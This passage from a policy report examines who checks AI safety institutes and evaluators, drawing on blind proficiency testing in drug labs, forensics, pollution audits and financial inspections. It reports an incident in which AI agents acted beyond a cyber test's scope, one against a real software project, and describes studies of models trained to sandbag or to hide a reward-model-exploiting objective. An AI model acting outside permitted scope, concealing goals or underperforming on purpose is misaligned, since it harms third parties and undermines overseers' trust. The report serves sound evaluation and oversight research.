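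CAISI's position weakened during the year. In June a presidential executive order gave a testing role to another group. Gizmodo, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that some officials thought the order duplicated CAISI's work, and that CAISI might no longer be able to share its findings with the public. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

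It is less clear whether US findings bind anyone. The White House's process for vetting frontier models is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government did not plan to publish the framework behind it. A White House official also said that the government does not approve releases. Yet The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the administration blocked two Anthropic models over national security concerns and restored access only after weeks of negotiations. These reports don't show that a CAISI finding led to the block, but a developer could reasonably conclude that a bad result has consequences, even though no published rule specifies them.

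Secret criteria make it hard to check an evaluator. A reviewer who has neither the criteria nor the results can't tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

### Do they approve other evaluators?

Neither institute accredits, licenses or designates private evaluators, or sets criteria they must meet before they can work, but both influence them informally. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. An evaluator that uses Inspect adopts some of the institute's choices about how to run and score a test.

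Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that some uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, may require British firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. They propose that the institute help write the requirements for these firms and that UKAS then certify those that meet them. Government buyers would get a list of suppliers, and the firms could use their certification to win private customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say this would take the institute beyond its present remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen it.

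Cavanaugh and Camilleri call for "a high threshold of fidelity in evaluating models". An authority could check this by reading applicants' manuals or by requiring applicants to find known faults in a test model. The proposal doesn't specify such a test, but the institute has the staff to build the model.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would put a new Commerce Department official in charge of licensing evaluators. CAISI's work on best practice could inform the official's criteria, but no law gives CAISI that job.

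### The joint testing exercises

In November 2024 a group of governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members carried out three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025:

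| Exercise | Participants | Models and tasks | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Led by the US, the UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B; academic knowledge, invented answers about a supplied text, and use of several languages | Different members' methods, and two testing platforms |
| Languages, February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Two models with downloadable parameters; harmful requests in ten languages | AI graders against human graders, and one language against another |
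| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine members | Several models acting as agents; leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Ways of setting up and scoring tests of agents |

In the pilot, the members tested the same model but let some methods vary. They documented what each member did so they could discuss how the differences affected the results. They also ran the model through two platforms, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the tools worked together. They then debugged the code and analysed the results jointly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presents its main findings as lessons about method and process "rather than the output of the testing itself", so readers can't use them to work out which member was most accurate.

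The second exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) used common sets of requests, translated into each language, to test whether the models' safeguards held up equally well and how AI graders compared with human ones. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants attributed part of the problem to translations that ignored local culture, poorly tested instructions for the AI graders, and unclear guidelines for the human graders. These are faults in the evaluation rather than the models, and a single laboratory working only in English would have missed most of them.

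The UK, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, on AI agents, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The participants took tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to run such tests, because methods for testing agents were so new. UK AISI explains that all three exercises were meant to refine best practice.

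The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also written common guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which includes instructions on running and debugging an evaluation and tracking its results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue this work. An accreditation body could use such guidance to judge an evaluator's procedures, though a laboratory can follow good guidance and still get a wrong answer.

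### Why agreement would not prove the institutes right

These exercises are interlaboratory comparisons because several evaluators examined the same models. They resemble collaborative trials of a new method. They are not proficiency tests, because nobody set out to score the participants.

They also had no known right answer to the main question of how a model behaves, because nobody had built a fault into Llama 3.1 and hidden it from the participants. A disagreement between two institutes would therefore not show which was wrong, and they could also agree on the same mistake.

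Suppose five institutes each put the pathogen laboratory's 400 questions to the same model. Four ask each question once and report that the model gave useful help on two or three. The fifth rephrases the questions repeatedly and reports useful help on 60. An organiser that treated the consensus as the correct answer would fail the fifth institute, the only one that found the danger. If the organiser had trained the model to give useful help on exactly 60 questions when pressed, it would know the correct answer and fail the other four instead.

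Human grades were the closest thing to a reference answer in the language exercise. If a Telugu speaker reads a reply and decides that it helps with fraud, their judgment is a reasonable standard for an AI grader. But it only checks how the evaluator scored replies the model gave, so it can't reveal a dangerous reply that nobody drew out.

Joint work also makes shared mistakes more likely. Participants who debug their code together will get better at testing, which was the purpose, but their results are no longer independent. Inspect creates the same problem, since most institutes use it and an unnoticed fault in the software could affect all their results in the same direction.

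### Who reviews the institutes?

Ministers are responsible for both institutes, and national legislatures and public auditors can examine them like other public bodies. Legislators and auditors can ask whether an institute spends its money well, manages conflicts of interest and does what ministers promised. They are much less likely to notice if it has missed a dangerous ability in a model.

The figures they receive may not help much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI highly effective partly because it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and cite its parent department's annual report. This is good evidence that the testing is useful, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the institute missed, so we can't tell from the figure whether it finds most of them or one in ten.

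In the United States, the White House has become more involved in supervising CAISI. This might solve some coordination problems, but senior officials have an interest in American companies' success, so they might be slower to question a reassuring finding than an alarming one. ABC News reports concerns about CAISI's independence.

Outside scientists can check some of UK AISI's work because its tools and many of its tests are public. A university group can look for mistakes in the code or rerun a test on a public model. The most important evaluations are much harder to replicate, because the institute has good reason to keep questions about weapons secret and may have tested a version of the model that is never released to the public. CAISI now publishes too little for outsiders to replicate its recent evaluations.

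The institutes can also check each other. UK AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less capable of cyberattacks than the leading American models. Teams that test together can catch each other's mistakes, but they would learn more about their own accuracy if they sometimes tested a model separately and recorded their conclusions before comparing them.

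UK AISI has gone further in checking itself. In December 2025 it published an *auditing game*, an exercise to evaluate ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. It also has a statistical framework for assessing AI graders. Both are promising, but the institute chose when to run them and what to publish.

### The test that went wrong in July 2026

UK AISI uses two simulated computer networks to measure how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. To compare the networks, its staff ran seven models on them with internet access, for a total of 122 runs. In some runs, agents acted outside the test, and one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, acted against a real software project. The institute found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

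UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, is frank about the institute's own part:

- Staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.
- They had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. This was common practice among evaluators.
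- Nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic afterwards.
- The instructions did not tell agents to avoid acting against real people.
- In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.

The last fault matters for accuracy as well as safety, because an agent that thinks a task has no permitted solution may give up and score below its ability. The institute has since added checks that tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. An outside expert who reviewed the files before July might have found the mistake, but nobody outside the institute is publicly known to have had that job.

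In October, UK AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its work. The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, supported the changes. Its help probably added useful expertise, but advising on repairs is not an independent review of what went wrong.

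Later that month, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). This review argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, but it is mostly about why the model acted as it did, as is the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Neither document reviews the institute's competence as an evaluator.

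Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. The analysis confirms that internet access was deliberate, that it was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, and that the safeguards were off. Anthropic had separate access to the evidence and could in principle have contradicted the institute. But it also developed the model, so it had a stake in how people divided the blame between the model and the test.

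UK AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on an independent review, and that the two were still discussing its scope. Four months later, no result appears to be public. METR has a signed agreement with Anthropic, but this covers incidents in Anthropic's own testing, in which a misconfiguration connected models to the open internet. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR.

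A review of UK AISI on similar terms would be valuable. With transcripts from before July, METR could check whether misconfigured tasks had affected earlier results that the institute gave to developers and ministers. The institute has said that it is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour by models, but that is a different question from whether the tasks were misconfigured, and the institute is again checking its own work.

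### Should one body test models and supervise other testers?

The best argument for giving a safety institute both roles is its expertise. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and UK AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Its staff know which methods currently draw out dangerous abilities, which an accreditation body would struggle to learn from a standard written three years ago. If a private evaluator called a model safe and the institute had already found otherwise, the institute could notice the conflict immediately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think no other public body is currently better placed to support the British assurance industry.

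An institute is also free of some commercial pressures. It doesn't charge developers fees or need private evaluators as customers.

However, an institute that tests models has its own methods and would naturally judge other evaluators by them. Suppose it always stopped an agent after a fixed amount of compute, and a private laboratory found a new danger by letting the agent run ten times longer. The institute might mark the laboratory down for breaking protocol. EU law avoids a version of this conflict by barring notifying authorities from doing the work of notified bodies.

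Another problem is that the UK institute depends on developers for access to models, because it has no legal right to it. If the institute refused to approve a laboratory that developers liked, or approved one that they found too strict, they could share fewer models with it. A supervisor needs to be able to make such unpopular decisions. CAISI has to satisfy the White House as well as developers.

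Limited capacity is another argument against having the institute inspect evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, and engineers who inspect evaluators would have less time to test models.

Splitting the work between UK AISI and UKAS seems better than giving it all to one of them. UK AISI could build test models with hidden faults and advise on the requirements, while UKAS decided which evaluators passed. UKAS would gain expertise it lacks, and the institute would not have the final say over organisations that might disagree with it. The institute should also be tested, on models built by someone else, because otherwise it would be the least-tested evaluator in the system while designing the tests for the others.

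Other countries' institutes or an international body could supply those models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported in October that the UK was preparing to call for international regulation of AI. No public plan for an international monitoring body appears to include checking the accuracy of national institutes. If governments created such a body, it could send the same altered model to every member and score their reports against the known answer. Governments might resist having their institutes graded, particularly if the results were public. A monitoring body that relied on the institutes' reports without testing them would repeat their mistakes.

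## What happened when other fields tested their assessors?

Tests of assessors in other fields have often exposed errors that ordinary supervision missed. Drug-testing laboratories did worse on test samples disguised as patients' urine than on samples they knew were tests. In the Indian state of Gujarat, repeat measurements exposed false reports by certified pollution auditors. Undercover reporters found a European notified body that was satisfied with the design of an invented hip implant, modelled on one recalled for safety reasons. By contrast, a crime laboratory in Houston has run blind tests of its own staff for years, and its published results contain few wrong answers. It is harder to show that testing makes assessors better, because most reforms changed several things at once.

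### The breast implants that passed every audit

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Around 300,000 women received PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system, and its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

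In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for the implant maker PIP. According to the judgment, TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP over ten years but never examined its business records or had an implant tested. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved gel. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. French appeal courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

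The PIP case shows that an assessor could follow the prescribed procedure for a decade without learning what was in the product. Nobody had tested whether TÜV Rheinland's audits would detect a substituted material. However, PIP set out to deceive its auditors, and we can't infer from one fraud how many others TÜV Rheinland would have caught.

### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* came close to running such a test. Their reporters posed as the manufacturer of a fictitious metal hip implant. Experts had modelled it on an implant that its maker recalled in 2010, so the organisers knew that a competent assessor should object to the design.

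The reporters approached 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies for medical devices. According to *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), they eventually submitted their dossier to one, which was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. The visit would presumably have exposed the hoax, because there was no factory, but it would not have corrected the judgement about the design, which was the part that could have hurt patients.

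Accounts differ about what happened elsewhere. Mesh Medical Device News Desk reports that the full application and payment went to a body in Slovakia, and only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes provisional approvals in both Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The Hungarian authorities disputed the newspaper's account of their assessors. After an official inquiry, the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* stated that the Hungarian bodies knew about the risks and issued no certificate, contract or offer because they had too little data about the device.

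These disagreements come from the design of the exercise. The reporters knew the correct verdict on the implant, but the 14 bodies did not all receive the same file, and nobody had published rules for scoring them. A body that was friendly in a sales meeting might have rejected the dossier a month later. A fair summary is that one assessor read the file and failed the test, while the exercise showed more about how the other 13 treated customers than about how they judged devices.

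Reporters posing as an implant manufacturer heard how notified bodies and their partners sold their services, because they seemed to be paying clients. One Czech representative told them that "we are on your side, not the side of patients". *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul with a company that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. The company's staff said in their sales pitch that they could effectively guarantee the implant access to the European market. Newcastle University adds that a notified body varied its fee according to whether the device passed.

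Godlee, the *BMJ*'s editor, defended the deception partly by pointing to an earlier experiment, a better test of how well people read files. In a trial published in 1998, the journal sent 420 reviewers a research paper into which its staff had inserted eight weaknesses, without telling the reviewers that it was a fake. The 221 who sent back a report noticed two of the eight on average. Every reviewer received the same paper and the organisers knew all the faults, so they could count what each person had missed. The reviewers may have missed less than the count suggests, since someone who finds one fatal flaw may see no reason to list the rest.

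### Reforms for medical device assessors

Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, responded to the hip investigation by making its code of conduct compulsory for members. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, the association said the code would clarify how members organised themselves, managed competence and carried out assessments. It also accepted stronger and more uniform surveillance by governments.

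The EU tightened its own rules in 2013 and again in its medical device regulation of 2017, which introduced a much fuller set of checks than the AI Act has:

- When a body applies for designation, a joint team assesses it together with the national authority. The team normally has one expert from the European Commission and two from other member states.
- The national authority reviews each notified body at least once a year, including a visit to its premises.
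- The authority also watches the body's staff while they audit a manufacturer.
- It rereads some of the body's assessments of technical and clinical documents, to check the conclusions that the body drew from them.
- The notified body must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices.

Unannounced visits directly address what went wrong at PIP, but they test the manufacturer. The joint teams, observers and file reviewers do examine the assessor, and the foreign experts on the joint teams should make it harder for a country to protect a weak local company. None of these checks requires a device with a known fault, so a notified body could still pass them all without anyone measuring how many bad designs it approves.

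The clearest result of the reforms is that there are fewer notified bodies. Godlee counted 78 in 2012. Only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021, and about 50 by 2025. Stricter admission may have removed weak assessors, but some bodies merged, some left when the UK left the EU, and others may have decided the work no longer paid. The shortage also helped persuade legislators to give manufacturers several more years to replace their old certificates.

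It is much less clear whether the remaining bodies make fewer mistakes. In a second sting, before the 2017 regulation applied, the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten convinced notified bodies that netting from a bag of mandarin oranges was surgical mesh (Lenzer, 2018). Nobody appears to have repeated the test under the new rules and published the results. Even if every body passed, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible, because the same law changed the designation process, the monitoring, the visits to manufacturers and the demands for clinical evidence.

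### Blind samples in drug-testing laboratories

Researchers studying drug-testing laboratories were the first to make a persuasive case for blind tests. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985), published in JAMA, examined 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone clinics in the United States. The researchers prepared urine samples with known contents, and the clinics sent them to the laboratories as if they came from patients.

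| Drug | Samples with the drug that a laboratory got wrong | Samples without the drug that a laboratory got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–7% or less |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

Each range runs from the best laboratory to the worst. For four of the six drugs, at least one laboratory missed every sample that contained the drug. Customers might therefore have received excellent or useless results depending on which laboratory they used, and they had no easy way to tell which. A false result could lead a clinic to overlook a relapse or punish a patient who had taken nothing.

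The laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests. Hansen, Caudill and Boone concluded that the laboratories took greater care with these samples than with routine work. An authority that looked only at results from declared tests would have overestimated the laboratories' reliability.

This is the most direct evidence here that blinding matters, but it dates from 1985 and covers only thirteen laboratories. They worked for methadone clinics and may not have represented the whole industry even then, and laboratory methods have improved since. Some of the drugs may also have been missed because of insensitive equipment rather than carelessness. A declared test could have revealed the equipment problem, but not how staff treated ordinary samples.

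US officials soon took up the method. While they were developing accreditation guidelines for urine testing, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, ran a pilot with 50 commercial laboratories. They spiked drug-free urine with commonly abused drugs at concentrations typical of casual use, left some samples clean, and submitted samples both openly and blind. The clean samples were essential because a laboratory that called everything positive would otherwise have scored perfectly. But the laboratories had volunteered, and bad ones might have chosen not to take part. Federal rules issued the same year required government agencies that tested their employees to mix blind samples into the urine they sent for analysis.

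### Houston's blind programme

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has run blind tests since 2015, alongside the declared tests its accreditation requires. When it announced the programme, it pointed out that analysts in nearly every American forensic laboratory knew when they were being tested (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

The centre's quality division makes up the cases and knows the expected answers. Before starting in each discipline, it studied how real evidence arrived, so that the fake cases would look the same. The centre also has case managers, who deal with the police and pass the work to analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes this buffer as necessary for blind testing. Analysts who could phone the detective about a case would soon discover that the detective was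 fictitious.

Analysts rarely recognised the blind samples as tests. From 2015 to 2018 the quality division submitted 973 samples, and analysts completed 901. They identified 51 as tests, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Even this low rate should be monitored, because an analyst who spots one fake may start to look for others.

The blood alcohol results were reassuring. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers 317 blind cases between September 2015 and July 2018. In 228 of them, the quality division targeted one of five alcohol concentrations, the lowest being 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual American limit for drivers. The other 89 contained no alcohol, and the analysts reported all of them correctly. As with any proficiency test, this one could still have missed rare errors. If the laboratory's true false-positive rate had been 3.3 per cent,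 it would have had about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 89 right.

The results for firearms examination were harder to interpret. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners completed 51 blind cases, making 570 decisions about bullets and cartridge cases. The centre judged none of the results unsatisfactory. But in 40.3 per cent of the comparisons where the items were known to have come from the same gun or from different guns, the examiners reported that they could not tell. Those answers may have been justified, because some bullets carry too few marks to compare. Still, whether the examiners made "no errors" depends on how inconclusive answers are scored. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would make no mistakes but provide no useful evidence, so a blind test has to count inconclusive answers as well as mistakes.

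The centre chose the cases, ran the tests and employed the analysts, and a laboratory willing to test itself this way may well be better than average. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how other crime laboratories perform, but much stronger evidence that a working laboratory can keep up blind testing for years.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these tests was designed to measure whether a new system of supervision changed how assessors behave. The best experiment on that question took place in Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must commission a yearly audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different way of hiring and checking the auditors.

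The existing system had many rules for auditors. Each audit team needed specified degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports. However, the factory chose and paid its auditor, and almost nobody checked the readings. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

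The study covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned to a random 20 per cent of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew about the 20 per cent chance but not which sites the colleges would visit.
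4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided by the normal spread (the standard deviation) of the colleges' readings for that pollutant. A score of zero meant that the two readings matched. For organic pollution in waste water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the spread was 203. If a college measured 191 and the auditor had reported 29, just inside the limit, the auditor would score (29 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8. The researchers then averaged the scores for the different pollutants. Averaging lets a reading that is too high cancel out one that is too low, but this probably mattered little because auditors nearly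 always erred in the factory's favour.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to factories under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the colleges' measurements. Auditors who had not measured anything seem to have chosen figures that complied but were not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

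Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some remained, since 39 per cent of the reported particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' measurements. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which were still well above the limits. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations, so these factories also had the most reason to cut pollution.

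Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, so better training or a stricter entry exam would not have fixed the problem.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every factory in the new system received all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat measurements. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could pay a well-funded auditor extra on the side.

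There is some evidence on individual parts, though it does not come from randomisation. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a client's site rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might recheck those factories too. Both findings suggest that checking had an effect of its own.

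An 80 per cent improvement should not be expected elsewhere, because the trial covered mostly textile factories in two regions and the auditors started from a very low level of honesty. The colleges could also use the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, which gave the researchers a good substitute for a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist David Rahman in which the supervisor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. They did not need to do this because pollution varies enough by itself, but a supervisor would need it more where faults are rare.

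### Inspections of financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has checked the work of listed companies' auditors in the United States for more than 20 years. Brundage and colleagues use it as the model for the AI oversight body they propose. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and most others every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. Few other regimes publish so much data on the quality of assessors.

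The main figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
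| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Other auditors do worse. Inspectors found problems in 39 per cent of all the audits they examined in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). In 2025, they found problems in 66 per cent of the brokerage firm audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

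These are not error rates like a drug laboratory's. According to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), an inspector picks an audit, usually because it looks risky, and reads part of the auditor's file. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for their risk and 12 at random, so the results do not represent the firm's work as a whole. In one of the three deficient audits, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units. This was a gap in the audit, but the prices may still have been right.

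The inspector often can't find out whether the accounts are correct, because the PCAOB has no direct access to the company's books or managers. It sees only what the auditor kept and what the company published. A deficient audit file therefore doesn't prove that the accounts are wrong. The file can also be complete when the accounts are false, if the company forged its invoices well enough to fool the auditor, and the same documents are then likely to fool the inspector. PCAOB inspections don't use known-answer tests, in which the organiser would plant a false invoice in the books of an invented company and see whether the auditor found it.

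The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent in a year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication, and the PCAOB can remove findings. The four firms' latest reports were dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

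The commentator admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential. An AI model calculated that chance alone would produce a fall this large about once in 14,000 times, and the commentator checked the calculation. That seems enough to rule out simple chance. But the calculation doesn't show whether the fall came from better audits, easier inspections or a different choice of files, and the PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. They may soon become even less comparable, because the PCAOB's chair plans to overhaul the inspections, as Cohn reported in June (*PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026).

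An auditor's score depends on the judgement of whoever inspects it, so someone has to test the inspectors too. One way would be to give today's inspectors some files from 2023, with the old findings removed, and see whether they still object to them.

### Blinding, re-checking and pay

The case for blinding depends mainly on the drug laboratories, because Hansen, Caudill and Boone could compare results from declared and disguised samples. Houston's programme has no such comparison, and only one notified body clearly judged the hip implant's dossier. This evidence supports the view that a declared test can make an assessor look better than it is. It gives much weaker support for the idea that blind tests improve ordinary work, since none of these studies compared laboratories that faced blind tests with similar ones that did not.

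There is better evidence that re-checking changes behaviour, from the Gujarat trial, although that trial combined it with new rules on pay and assignment. Financial audit offers a rough comparison, because companies there still pay their own auditors. If the recent improvement in audit is real, inspections may have raised standards without a change in who pays. Doubts about the 2025 figures make the improvement very uncertain, but the Big Four's rate had already fallen from 26 to 20 per cent the year before.

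The undercover reporters found assessors who openly courted the clients who paid them, and the Gujarat trial suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the client can help. But the drug laboratories made serious mistakes without this conflict of interest, since they worked for clinics that gained nothing from a wrong result, not for the patients whose urine they tested. Independent payment removes a reason to hide faults, but it doesn't help assessors notice them.

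## How could the performance of a frontier AI evaluator be tested?

An organiser could plant faults in some AI models, leave others sound, and ask an evaluator to identify the faulty ones. The organiser would then count missed faults and false alarms. Researchers have run small exercises like this since 2025, mostly to learn which auditing methods work. These exercises show that such a test is possible, but their models and scoring rules would need several changes before a regulator could use them to approve or reject an organisation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes proficiency tests for AI evaluators, blind where feasible, under ISO/IEC's standard for test organisers.

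### Choosing the skill

No single test can show that an evaluator is good at assessing AI in general, so the organiser has to choose which skill to test. In *measurement*, the evaluator reports a number, such as the share of 400 questions about pathogens on which a model gives useful help. In *detection*, the evaluator looks for a fault that nobody has described to it, such as a habit of favouring one government's interests. An evaluator could be excellent at measurement but poor at detection, because scoring answers to prepared questions is different from guessing what to ask.

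Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions it examined. The same limit makes sense for the evaluator's own test result. If the pathogen laboratory passed a measurement test, an official could trust its percentages a little more, but would still know nothing about its ability to find a hidden fault.

The organiser also has to decide how much access to the model to give the evaluator. Ideally, this matches the access the evaluator has in its ordinary work, since a team that passes when it can inspect a model's internal parameters may fail when a developer only lets it send the model messages.

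### Planting a fault

A *model organism* is an AI model that researchers have trained to show a chosen behaviour, named by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Researchers usually make one by training an ordinary model further on examples of the behaviour. Because they put the behaviour there, they know what an evaluator should find.

The fault doesn't have to be dangerous. An organiser could test the pathogen laboratory without writing a weapon recipe by inventing a harmless substance, teaching a model how to make it, and training the model to give the instructions only to a user who keeps rephrasing the question.

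*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known exercise. They spent months building a version of Claude trained to exploit *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught it 52 invented biases of these systems, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to conceal its objective.

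Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its internal parameters and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. Marks said such an audit takes a team a few days.

Access probably explains much of the result, since the successful teams could search the training data and look inside the model, but four teams are too few to be sure. If exactly one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The exercise also used only one model, so it shows that detection is possible but provides almost no evidence of how reliable any team is.

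### Adding sound models

UK AISI's auditing game looks more like an exam. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared three sound models and two that deliberately underperformed in some tests. Some of the five also had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, so a quirk alone was not enough to identify a faulty model.

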